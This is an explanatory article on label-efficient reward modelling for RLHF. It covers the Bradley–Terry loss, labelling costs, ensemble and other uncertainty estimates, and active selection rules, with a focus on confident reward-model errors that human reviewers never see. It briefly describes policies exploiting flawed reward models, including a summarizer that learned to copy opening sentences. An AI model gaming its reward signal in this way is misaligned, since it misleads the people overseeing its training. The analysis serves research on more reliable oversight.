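# Label-efficient reward modelling and the errors human overseers do not see

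## How reward models learn from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers train it on preference labels, which are people's judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which is the AI system that users will talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT made it widely known in 2022, and it has been a standard part of building chat assistants since.

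People are too slow to grade every response that a policy produces during training, so a reward model fitted to a much smaller number of human judgements grades them instead. A line of research now tries to reduce the number of judgements further. Researchers can easily count the labels saved, but it is harder to find out which mistakes remain in the scores and whether anyone ever looks at them.

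### From one comparison to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, as an example. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The person chose GPT-4's answer.

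That choice is one preference label, and it carries very little information. It includes no grade or reason, so it doesn't show whether the correct name, the politeness or the extra length decided it. The winning response can also be wrong. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen.

The reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model. Developers take off the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put on one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

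P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged.

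Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each label the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model early in training gives the Zuma answer 1.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.5. It then assigns the person's choice, Ramaphosa, a probability of σ(−1), or 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the Ramaphosa score and lowers the Zuma score. If a few more steps bring the Ramaphosa score to 1.8 and the Zuma score to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

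A label changes the reward model more when the model's prediction was further from the person's choice. The size of the gradient on the score difference equals one minus the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model scores one response three points above the other, the gradient is 0.05 when that ranking is correct, so the label has little effect, and 0.95 when it is wrong, about twenty times as large. The most informative labels are therefore those that correct confident mistakes. Before labelling, however, the two cases look identical because both show a three-point gap.

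With the reward model in place, the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the algorithm maximises is, on average over prompts and responses,

r(x, y) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt and y the response. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage, and τ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is flawed.

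Some developers train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by replacing the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's. Several studies of label savings use DPO. They measure how the labels affected a policy, so they don't show how good a reward model the same labels would have produced.

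### What labels cost

An early and influential system for summarising text used a little under 100,000 comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculated that making about that many would take one person just over four years of full-time work, at five minutes per comparison, 40 hours a week and 52 weeks a year.

More recent projects report figures of the same order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than twenty trained annotators, who could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which works out to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. The dataset holds 40 million pairs, and people did not check the great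 majority of them.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) released 40,476 pairs of responses in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two to explain their choice. More than 6,400 annotators took part, many with degrees or work experience in the subject. Each "label" in the dataset therefore represents at least three human judgements, which matters when comparing label counts between papers.

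The price of preference data varies widely. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per human example, based on what an earlier crowdwork project paid, compared with one or two cents for an example that AI models write and label. Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract at around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, with more data discarded from the early batches than from later ones. He also says the expense recurs partly because preference data works best when the responses come from the current policy or a closely related one, so a dataset loses value when the model changes.

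### Label efficiency

Label efficiency is the number of human labels that an ordinary method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number that the new method needs to reach the same level.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make the largest recent claim of label efficiency in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a model with nine billion parameters and measured its win rate, meaning how often its responses beat those of the same model before RLHF. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. They also project that a million labels could match a billion, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the 200,000 prompts they trained on. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices and also judged the win rate. The tenfold saving is a real result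 about learning one fixed scoring function, but people's choices are less uniform.

A ratio of this kind also depends on the metric. Gleave and Irving used held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model agreed with the person on 50,719 human comparisons of summaries kept out of training. A benchmark score works similarly, but uses test items whose answers the benchmark's makers have checked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Win rate measures the final policy trained with the reward model, not the reward model itself.

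These measures can give very different results for the same dataset. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had an algorithm choose which responses to compare and an AI model label them. For a policy trained with DPO and tested on four standard benchmarks, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the algorithm beat 60,000 pairs chosen at random, a ratio of at least six. A reward model tested on RewardBench 2 needed about 40,000 pairs to match the result from the full dataset, a ratio of 1.5.

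One of the comparison methods pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes that the large model's is better, so it uses no labels. It gave the best average policy result of any method, so by that measure its label efficiency is infinite. But it came last on RewardBench 2, where it improved the reward model by 0.10, compared with 0.28 for random pairs.

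Policies may fail to reflect such differences partly because policy training saturates. Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models and found that the policies performed about equally well across reward model benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, provided the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. Benchmark scores were much better at predicting the results of best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the observation that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield stronger policies. Win rate is therefore a poor guide to the remaining errors, since a method can use a tenth of the labels and leave the win rate unchanged, yet produce a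 reward model that makes many more mistakes.

Label counts can also overstate how much effort a method saves. If comparing a pair can take ten seconds or five minutes, a method that sends people only the difficult pairs may reduce their hours by a much smaller percentage than it reduces the number of labels.

### Three kinds of hard case

Dropping the label on an easy comparison does little harm, but dropping it on a hard one can do more. A comparison can be hard because people disagree about it, or because the model is unsure or confidently wrong.

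People often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets and found that annotators had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Carelessness explained little of this. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, some people prefer a 356-word response and others a 53-word one. More labels would measure such a split more precisely but would not remove it, so statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty. Reward models tend to miss this disagreement. One leading model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most of them had called a tie. Dataset builders also often discard evidence of disagreement. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed pairs on which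 their annotators remained far apart.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt that comes from too little data. A reward model trained on few legal questions may give two legal answers nearly equal scores even though every lawyer would pick the same one. More labels help in this case. But the model can also predict a probability of 0.5 when people disagree about which answer is better, and the number alone does not distinguish the two cases. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual convention for separating them. The convention assigns the randomness to the label, which the Bradley–Terry formula treats as the toss of a weighted coin, and counts any doubt about the score itself as model uncertainty. A single score cannot express that doubt, so researchers often train an ensemble, several reward models for the same task, and look at how far they differ.

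A reward model makes a confident error when it scores the worse response far above the better one, and the scores alone don't reveal the mistake. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 433 errors by an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the original RewardBench, some with margins as large as 20 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 20-point margin corresponds to odds of about 485 million to one in favour of the wrong response. Training on graded judgements ("slightly better", "much better") cut the errors to 282 and left none with a margin above roughly 2.5. A change in the scale of the scores could explain some of the narrowing, but not the drop in the number of errors.

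*CAMEL* (2026) reports that low-confidence decisions made up most of the errors in its training data, and that accuracy rose steeply with confidence. This is somewhat reassuring, but a minority of errors can still lie far from the 50% line, and a search for doubtful cases will miss them.

### Oversight quality

Here, oversight quality means how accurate the training signal is overall, how accurate it is on hard or rare cases, and how well people know where it is wrong.

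A reward model is accurate only if it agrees with what a careful person would decide, which is not always what the label records. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed labellers under time pressure, who had treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. A reward model could score very well against held-out labels like these and still pass on the same mistake.

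Averages can hide a loss as well. Take an invented test of 1,000 comparisons, of which 950 concern everyday requests and 50 concern dangerous drug interactions. A developer replaces an older reward model with one that needed far fewer labels:

| | Everyday requests (950) | Drug interactions (50) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older reward model | 760 right (80%) | 40 right (80%) | 800 right (80%) |
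| Newer reward model | 855 right (90%) | 25 right (50%) | 880 right (88%) |

Overall accuracy has risen by eight points, and on drug interactions the newer model does no better than a coin.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern in milder form. In Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B has a slightly higher average score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet used as a judge, 76.7 against 75.4. But on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter, the reward model scores 37.2 and Claude scores 54.4.

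The table also doesn't show how many of the errors people see. Suppose the developer has a person check every comparison in which the model gives its preferred response a probability below 0.6. If 8 of the older model's 10 drug-interaction errors fall below that threshold, the person doesn't see the other 2. If the newer model is more confident, and only 5 of its 25 errors fall below the threshold, the person doesn't see the other 20.

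## Estimating what a reward model does not know

Most label-saving methods rely on an estimate of where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Researchers have built several measures of this, from a single probability to a hundred small networks used together. *RewardUQ* points out that most studies pick one measure and report its effect on the final system without examining how good the measure is.

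### The probability from a single model

The cheapest estimate is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model already supplies, with a value near 0.5 taken as a sign of doubt.

Researchers usually judge such probabilities by their calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives its preferred response a probability of 0.7, people prefer that response about 70% of the time. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

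ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b and n is the total.

A reward model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no help in finding its errors. Suppose a model picks the right response in 62% of comparisons and assigns a confidence of 0.62 to every choice. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence cannot be used to find the wrong 38%. Suppose another model, equally accurate, assigns 0.98 to a quarter of the comparisons and 0.5 to the rest, and is right that often in each group. Its calibration error is also zero, but almost 99% of its mistakes are in the 0.5 group, so a person could find nearly all of them by checking three quarters of the data.

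A single model can also return a range instead of a number. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response would get, such as the level that a tenth of ratings fall below. The quantiles divide the scale into bands, and a response counts as doubtful if its likely ratings spread over wide bands. They choose the number of bands in an interval by conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that uses rated examples kept out of training. For each example, they count how many adjacent bands are needed to contain the actual rating. They then choose a count that would have been enough for, say, 90% of the examples, which with 999 examples is the 900th smallest count. Intervals built this way contain the true rating at least 90% of the time.

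That guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones, and a policy in training keeps producing responses that don't. The guarantee is also an average, so the intervals could miss every rating on a rare topic and still cover 90% of ratings overall. Pan and colleagues prove a further result for individual cases, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles are close to the true ones, which is doubtful on unfamiliar inputs. The width of an interval also reflects how much ratings vary from person to person, so it doesn't separate out the uncertainty that more labels would remove.

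### Ensembles

An ensemble is meant to separate uncertainty about the score from disagreement among people. In the version that Gleave and Irving used, each member starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and training then adjusts every layer. Each member counts a given comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so the members also learn from different data. Ideally, they will agree where the data determine the score and disagree elsewhere.

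If three ensemble members all give a response a 0.5 chance of winning, the average is 0.5 and the variance is zero, which suggests that people are split. If the members instead give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is about 0.11, which suggests that the reward model needs more data.

Raw scores are harder to compare across members than probabilities, because only score differences affect the predictions. Two members can agree on every comparison even if their scores for each response differ by ten points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this with a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* includes the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

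Training and storing a full ensemble takes a lot of computing resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, would take up roughly 90 GB. The paper instead uses a single backbone, the large part of the network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, with ten small heads that each turn the embedding into a score. This ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, about the same as one reward model, and training adjusts only 20,480 parameters. Other ways to save resources include giving each member its own small set of added weights throughout the network (LoRA adapters), or running one network several times with different random parts switched off and comparing the results (Monte Carlo dropout).

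### Gleave and Irving's negative result

Gleave and Irving tested the compute-intensive kind of ensemble, with a language model of 417 million parameters. They took 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and hid the labels. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and had an algorithm choose one whose label would be revealed, until 4,096 labels had been revealed. One algorithm chose the comparison with a predicted probability nearest 0.5, and another chose the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most. A third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training runs, none of them produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

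One possible explanation is that the uncertainty estimates were poor. Another is that the selection rules made poor use of good estimates. The comparisons may also have all been about equally informative, in which case no selection method could have helped.

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between ensemble members is a good guide to error. They needed known probabilities to measure error against, so they trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and measured how far the predictions were from the known probabilities. If disagreement is a good guide, ranking the comparisons by disagreement or by error should give roughly the same order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation. They found 0.25 with three members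 and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank, so many comparisons with large errors must have shown little disagreement.

When trained on all the data, the 417-million-parameter model was well calibrated overall, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which it had not seen in training. It is an example of a real system that is well calibrated but cannot reliably locate its own errors.

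Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Starting from a pretrained model makes it possible to learn from a few thousand labels, but it does so by keeping every member close to the same starting point. They suggested pretraining several language models, or finding a way to imitate ensembles with thousands of members.

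The experiment covers one narrow task, and its reward model was weak, agreeing with human labels on only about 62% of the Reddit test comparisons even after training on all the data. The algorithms could also choose only from existing pairs of summaries, when new pairs might have been more informative. These limits mean the experiment does not prove that active selection fails for language models, and later work has reported large savings in labels. The low correlation is harder to dismiss because it concerns the estimate itself rather than one way of using it.

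Eisenstein and colleagues tested the explanation the following year. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and the others to score its picks. Reward models that shared its pretraining rated the picks clearly higher than those that didn't. For both summaries and assistant replies, two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

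So shared pretraining does hide disagreement between ensemble members, as Gleave and Irving had guessed. Avoiding this means pretraining each member separately, which repeats the most expensive stage of building a language model. Much of the later work has instead used members that share even more.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network packs a large ensemble into one model. In the version that Asghari and colleagues built for their label-saving experiments, a shared backbone produces the embedding, and a main head turns it into the score that guides the policy. Alongside the main head are 100 pairs of small networks. One network in each pair, the prior network, keeps its random initial weights permanently. Training adjusts only its partner. The pair's score is the sum of the two outputs:

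r_k(x, y) = f_k(z) + g_k(z), for k = 1, …, 100

Here z is the embedding of prompt x and response y, f_k is the fixed prior network and g_k the trained one.

The fixed networks add random differences between the 100 scores that only data can remove. Where there are many labels, each trained network learns to cancel the random output of the fixed network paired with it and fit the labels, so the scores end up close together. The scores spread out where labels are scarce, because the random outputs are left uncorrected. The uncertainty estimate is the variance of the 100 resulting probabilities.

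Because the backbone is shared, all this adds well under 5% to the model's nine billion parameters. Labels update the backbone only through the main head, and the 100 pairs use whatever embedding the backbone produces. Melikidze and colleagues use a similar architecture to choose their comparisons. Asghari and colleagues judge their architecture by the policy's win rate, which also depends on how they train the policy, and do not report how closely the variance follows the reward model's errors.

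### Preference EKF

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a method called Preference EKF, which stores a probability distribution over the parameters of one model instead of storing many models. The name comes from the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.

For a large network that would normally be impossible. A Gaussian distribution over n parameters needs a table of n² variances and covariances, and for nine billion parameters the table would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Preference EKF lets the parameters vary in only 200 directions:

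θ = θ* + A·z

Here θ is the full set of parameters, θ* is a starting point from a short initial training run, z (unrelated to the embedding z above) is a list of 200 numbers, and the matrix A converts those numbers into changes to the full network. To build A, the method records the parameters during the initial run and picks out the 200 main directions in which they moved. The table then needs only 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries.

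Each new label updates the distribution once. If y is 1 when the first option won and 0 when it lost, and p is the predicted probability that it would win, the centre of the distribution moves by

change in z = K·(y − p)

The Kalman gain K is large in directions where the parameters are still uncertain and the label gives information about them. The same update narrows the distribution in those directions. The filter uses only the newest label, so it never has to retrain on the old ones. To estimate uncertainty, Zhou and Biyik draw 100 sets of parameters from the distribution and compare their predictions.

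Zhou and Biyik tested the approach on 12 simulated control tasks, using 60 comparisons of short stretches of movement per task and small networks with two 64-unit layers. It trained about five times faster than a five-member ensemble. They compared calibration on only one task, where it had the lowest calibration error of five methods. It came second to an ensemble there on the Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes. But nearly all the labels came from a formula. When a crowd of people provided the labels, none of the methods predicted them well, and a single Gaussian is poorly suited to a crowd with several distinct tastes. They say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of today's language models.

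### How well the estimates find errors

*RewardUQ* is the broadest recent comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models. It tests ensembles of 20 heads, ensembles of eight LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head, whose uncertainty is large when an embedding points in a direction that few training pairs covered. Each method gives a response a score with an uncertainty interval around it, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Few other evaluations measure confident errors as directly as *RewardUQ*, which reports a confident-false rate, the share of all comparisons on which the model is both confident and wrong.

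The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Heads on a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone came from an existing reward model than when it came from a general language model, so the quality of their uncertainty estimates depends heavily on what the backbone has already learned. Gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. With increasing size, the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct answers rose.

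Calibration again looked good, with errors mostly below 0.10. The paper also reports small calibration errors for the uncertainty intervals, but that measure penalises an interval only when the true frequency falls outside it, so a useless interval from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score. The confident-false rate also has a weakness, because it depends on a multiplier for the interval width, which the authors set to 2 for the ensemble of heads and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

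These results are averages over one benchmark, so they don't show what happens as inputs become less familiar. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests this by comparing uncertainty on ordinary chat with uncertainty on five specialised datasets unlike the training data. A useful estimate should be higher on the specialised datasets, but two ensemble methods gave much the same uncertainty on all of them as on ordinary chat. The paper was promoting a rival method, and its authors may not have tuned the ensembles as carefully, but the result is consistent with Gleave and Irving's correlations.

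Robotics supplies more exact measurements, because researchers can compare a world model's predictions of what a robot's camera will show after an action with what it then showed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studies world models that put several small predictors on one fixed image encoder, much as reward model ensembles put several heads on one backbone. The rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.678 in situations close to the robot's training task, but only 0.027 in random situations, which is indistinguishable from no correlation.

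Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, went further and changed the physics. Under normal conditions, the correlation was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead. When they made the floor slippery, so that a pushed block kept sliding, the error in the block's predicted position was 2.8 times as large, while disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. A robot and a chat assistant fail in different ways, so the numbers don't carry over, but the experiment shows that disagreement can fall while errors become much larger.

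### Mistakes that every member shares

The arithmetic of a shared backbone makes some of these failures unavoidable. In the Gemma ensemble described above, 20,480 parameters divided among ten heads makes 2,048 each, so each head's score is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers. For responses A and B, head k computes

r_k(A) − r_k(B) = w_k · (z_A − z_B)

where w_k is the head's list of weights and z_A and z_B are the two embeddings. Suppose the responses are identical except that one recommends 50 milligrams of a drug and the other 500, and the backbone gives both the same embedding. Every head then computes a difference of zero and a probability of 0.5, and the variance across heads is also zero. By the usual reading, that means people are evenly split and more labels won't help, when in fact any pharmacist would choose the same answer. The random prior networks in an epistemic neural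 network can't reveal the problem, because they too see only the embedding.

Real embeddings would rarely be identical, but the realistic case may be worse. The dangerous answer might also be longer and better organised. If every head has learned from the labels that such answers usually win, and the embedding barely reflects the dose, they will all score the dangerous answer much higher, making a confident error with no disagreement between them to reveal it.

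In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) argue that ensemble members sharing a backbone can differ in how much weight they give a feature, but not in which features exist. They predict that such ensembles will stay well calibrated on corrupted versions of familiar inputs but be worse at recognising unfamiliar ones. Their experiments with image and text classifiers support this.

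A better backbone would not always be enough. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, the image features contained evidence of the change, but the predictors had all learned to ignore how the block responded to being pushed, so they were wrong in the same way. Khan and Šiljak conclude that the predictors need a different design and that making them more diverse would not fix the problem.

Separate pretraining doesn't rule out shared mistakes either. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long, unresponsive reply that every member of an ensemble rated positively. They also found that even reward models with different pretraining shared some tendencies, such as giving higher scores to answers in list form. They argue that ensembles give useful warnings near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.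 They suspect the same is true of dropout and epistemic neural networks.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why collecting more of the same data may not reduce uncertainty. In Young's example, inputs fall into two regions, and all the training data come from the first, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In the second, every label equals the same hidden value, 0 or 1, about which the training data contain no information. One label from the second region would reveal this value, but even a million more from the first would leave the uncertainty about it unchanged.

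Young also proves that disagreement can understate or overstate uncertainty. Models trained across many datasets to predict as well as possible can agree completely while the hidden value remains unknown. In the setting closest to an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset, disagreement instead reflects the members' random starting weights, at a scale the developer chooses. Increasing that scale would make the ensemble look less certain about unfamiliar cases but would not show which of those cases it gets wrong.

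## Choosing which comparisons people label

Active selection works in rounds. In each round, the reward model, trained on the labels collected so far, scores a pool of unlabelled pairs with a formula called the acquisition rule. People label the pairs with the highest scores, and the model trains again. Most rules rely on the uncertainty estimates described above and share their faults. The choice of rule also matters, because two rules that use the same estimates can pick opposite pairs.

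### Doubtful pairs

The simplest rule picks the least-confident pair, the one whose predicted probability p is nearest 0.5. An equivalent version looks for the highest entropy:

H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

One way to choose comparisons is to rank them by the entropy of the reward model's prediction and label those with the highest entropy first. If p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first option, entropy is 0.69 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.20 at p = 0.95, so confident errors stay near the bottom of the ranking. Questions of taste, such as the choice between a gold and a silver necklace, can use up the labelling budget because p stays near 0.5 however many labels people supply.

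The least-confident rule can also concentrate labels on one kind of difficult pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built an artificial pool of 100 pairs described by 15 features. In 40 of the pairs, which all resembled one another, the two responses were nearly tied. The other 60 had clear winners and varied widely. The rule almost always selected near-ties. Even after 20,000 labels (pairs could be labelled repeatedly), it had determined the winner in far fewer pairs than the other methods, including random choice.

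A second rule looks for disagreement within an ensemble. With r_k as the score from head k, it picks the pair with the largest

Var_k [ σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)) ]

Asghari and colleagues use this rule with their 100 heads. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and they send the pair with the largest variance across the heads to be labelled. Unlike the least-confident rule, this rule stops selecting questions of taste once the heads all predict that opinion is split.

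In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative in tone. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." Only a label on the second pair can teach the reward model anything about tone. The example dates from before the heads had learned from any labels, so the variance came from random initial weights and mostly reflects how far apart the embeddings are. Later in training, the rule leaves out any pair on which the heads agree, including those on which they are all wrong.

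### D-optimal design

Both of these formulas score each pair separately, so a batch can contain fifty versions of one question. D-optimal design, a method from the classical statistics of experiments, scores the batch as a whole. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and describes each pair by the difference between the two responses' features, x = φ(A) − φ(B). The labelled pairs together give an information matrix:

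M = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) · x_i x_iᵀ

The outer product x xᵀ is a table of each feature difference multiplied by every other. The larger M is in some direction, the more precisely the labels determine the weights in that direction. D-optimal design means choosing the pairs that maximise M's determinant, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and the model currently gives each a weight of 1. Past labels mostly compared long answers with short ones, so M has 4 in the length position, 1 in the accuracy position and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 4. Five new pairs are available:

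| Pair | Difference in (length, accuracy) | p | p(1 − p) | Determinant after labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 9.00 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 4.05 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.105 | 4.42 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.105 | 5.68 |
| 5 | (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.35 |

For pair 1, the outer product has 4 in each diagonal position and −4 elsewhere. Multiplying by 0.25 and adding the result to M gives 5 and 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so the determinant is 5 × 2 − 1 = 9.

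Pair 1 compares a longer answer with a more accurate one, so its label will show which quality matters more to the labeller. The least-confident rule can't distinguish it from pair 2, whose answers are so similar that a label would reveal very little. The reward model is equally unsure about pairs 3 and 4, but pair 4 is more useful to label because past labels provide less information about accuracy.

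Pair 5 scores low because the model gives one response a probability of winning close to 1. Since p is the model's own estimate, the low score would be a mistake if the model had picked the wrong winner. At a margin of 20 points, like those of the worst errors on the original RewardBench, p(1 − p) is about two billionths. A pair the model got wrong by that much would almost never reach the top of the ranking, although its label would change the model more than most.

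D-optimal design also misses differences that the embedding doesn't represent. If two answers that recommend different drug doses have the same embedding, as in the earlier example, x is zero and the pair adds nothing to M. The least-confident rule would rank the pair first because p is exactly 0.5, but with a fixed backbone the label couldn't change the score difference.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested D-optimal design on the last layer of a small reward network that took language-model embeddings as input. It compared eight methods, with 20,000 candidate pairs per round and batches of 125 to 1,000 labels. D-optimal design and a version that also takes earlier labels into account did best at ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and at picking the best one. These two methods also varied less between runs and improved with smaller batches, which let the model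 retrain more often. Most methods learned faster when the labeller could compare responses to different prompts, and the least-confident rule gained the most.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the idea by using the same determinant to choose the labeller along with the comparison. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also extends it, replacing the feature difference with a difference in gradients, which describe how the policy's weights would have to change to raise each response's score. Its rule picks the pair whose gradients least resemble those of the pairs already labelled, so it can respond to differences that a last-layer embedding doesn't show. Because longer text tends to produce smaller gradients, Lin and colleagues had to rescale them first. Without this correction, the rule would have favoured short answers and left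 long ones unlabelled.

### The best answer or the widest gap

Another family of rules comes from dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm tries to find the best of several options by comparing two at a time. One such rule, double Thompson sampling, starts with an interval of plausible rewards for each response. It draws a random value from each interval and picks the response with the highest draw, then repeats the draws until a different response has the highest. The labeller compares those two responses. As the intervals narrow, the pairs increasingly consist of two strong responses, and weak ones go unlabelled.

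Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that look for a large difference in quality instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the response with the highest draw with the one that has the lowest. DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It gives each response an upper bound r + βs and a lower bound r − βs, where s is the standard deviation across the ensemble, and picks the pair that maximises σ(upper bound of A − lower bound of B). Because σ always increases, this is the same as maximising

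r(A) − r(B) + β·(s(A) + s(B))

Zhao and Jun's own rule maximises almost the opposite:

D(A, B) − |r(A) − r(B)|

Here D is the half-width of a confidence interval around the reward difference. The formula gives how much the interval must shrink before it excludes zero and makes the winner clear. Both rules give higher scores to uncertain pairs, but DeltaUCB adds the gap, while Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts it. For two pairs with gaps of 3 and 0.2 and an uncertainty term of 1 each, DeltaUCB gives scores of 4 and 1.2 and selects the pair with the wider gap. Zhao and Jun's rule gives scores of −2 and 0.8 and selects the near-tie.

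The rules serve different purposes. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that correctly predicts the winner of every pair, so they don't need another label on a pair whose winner is already clear. Melikidze and colleagues want data that will train a good policy, and pairs with a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer may work better for that.

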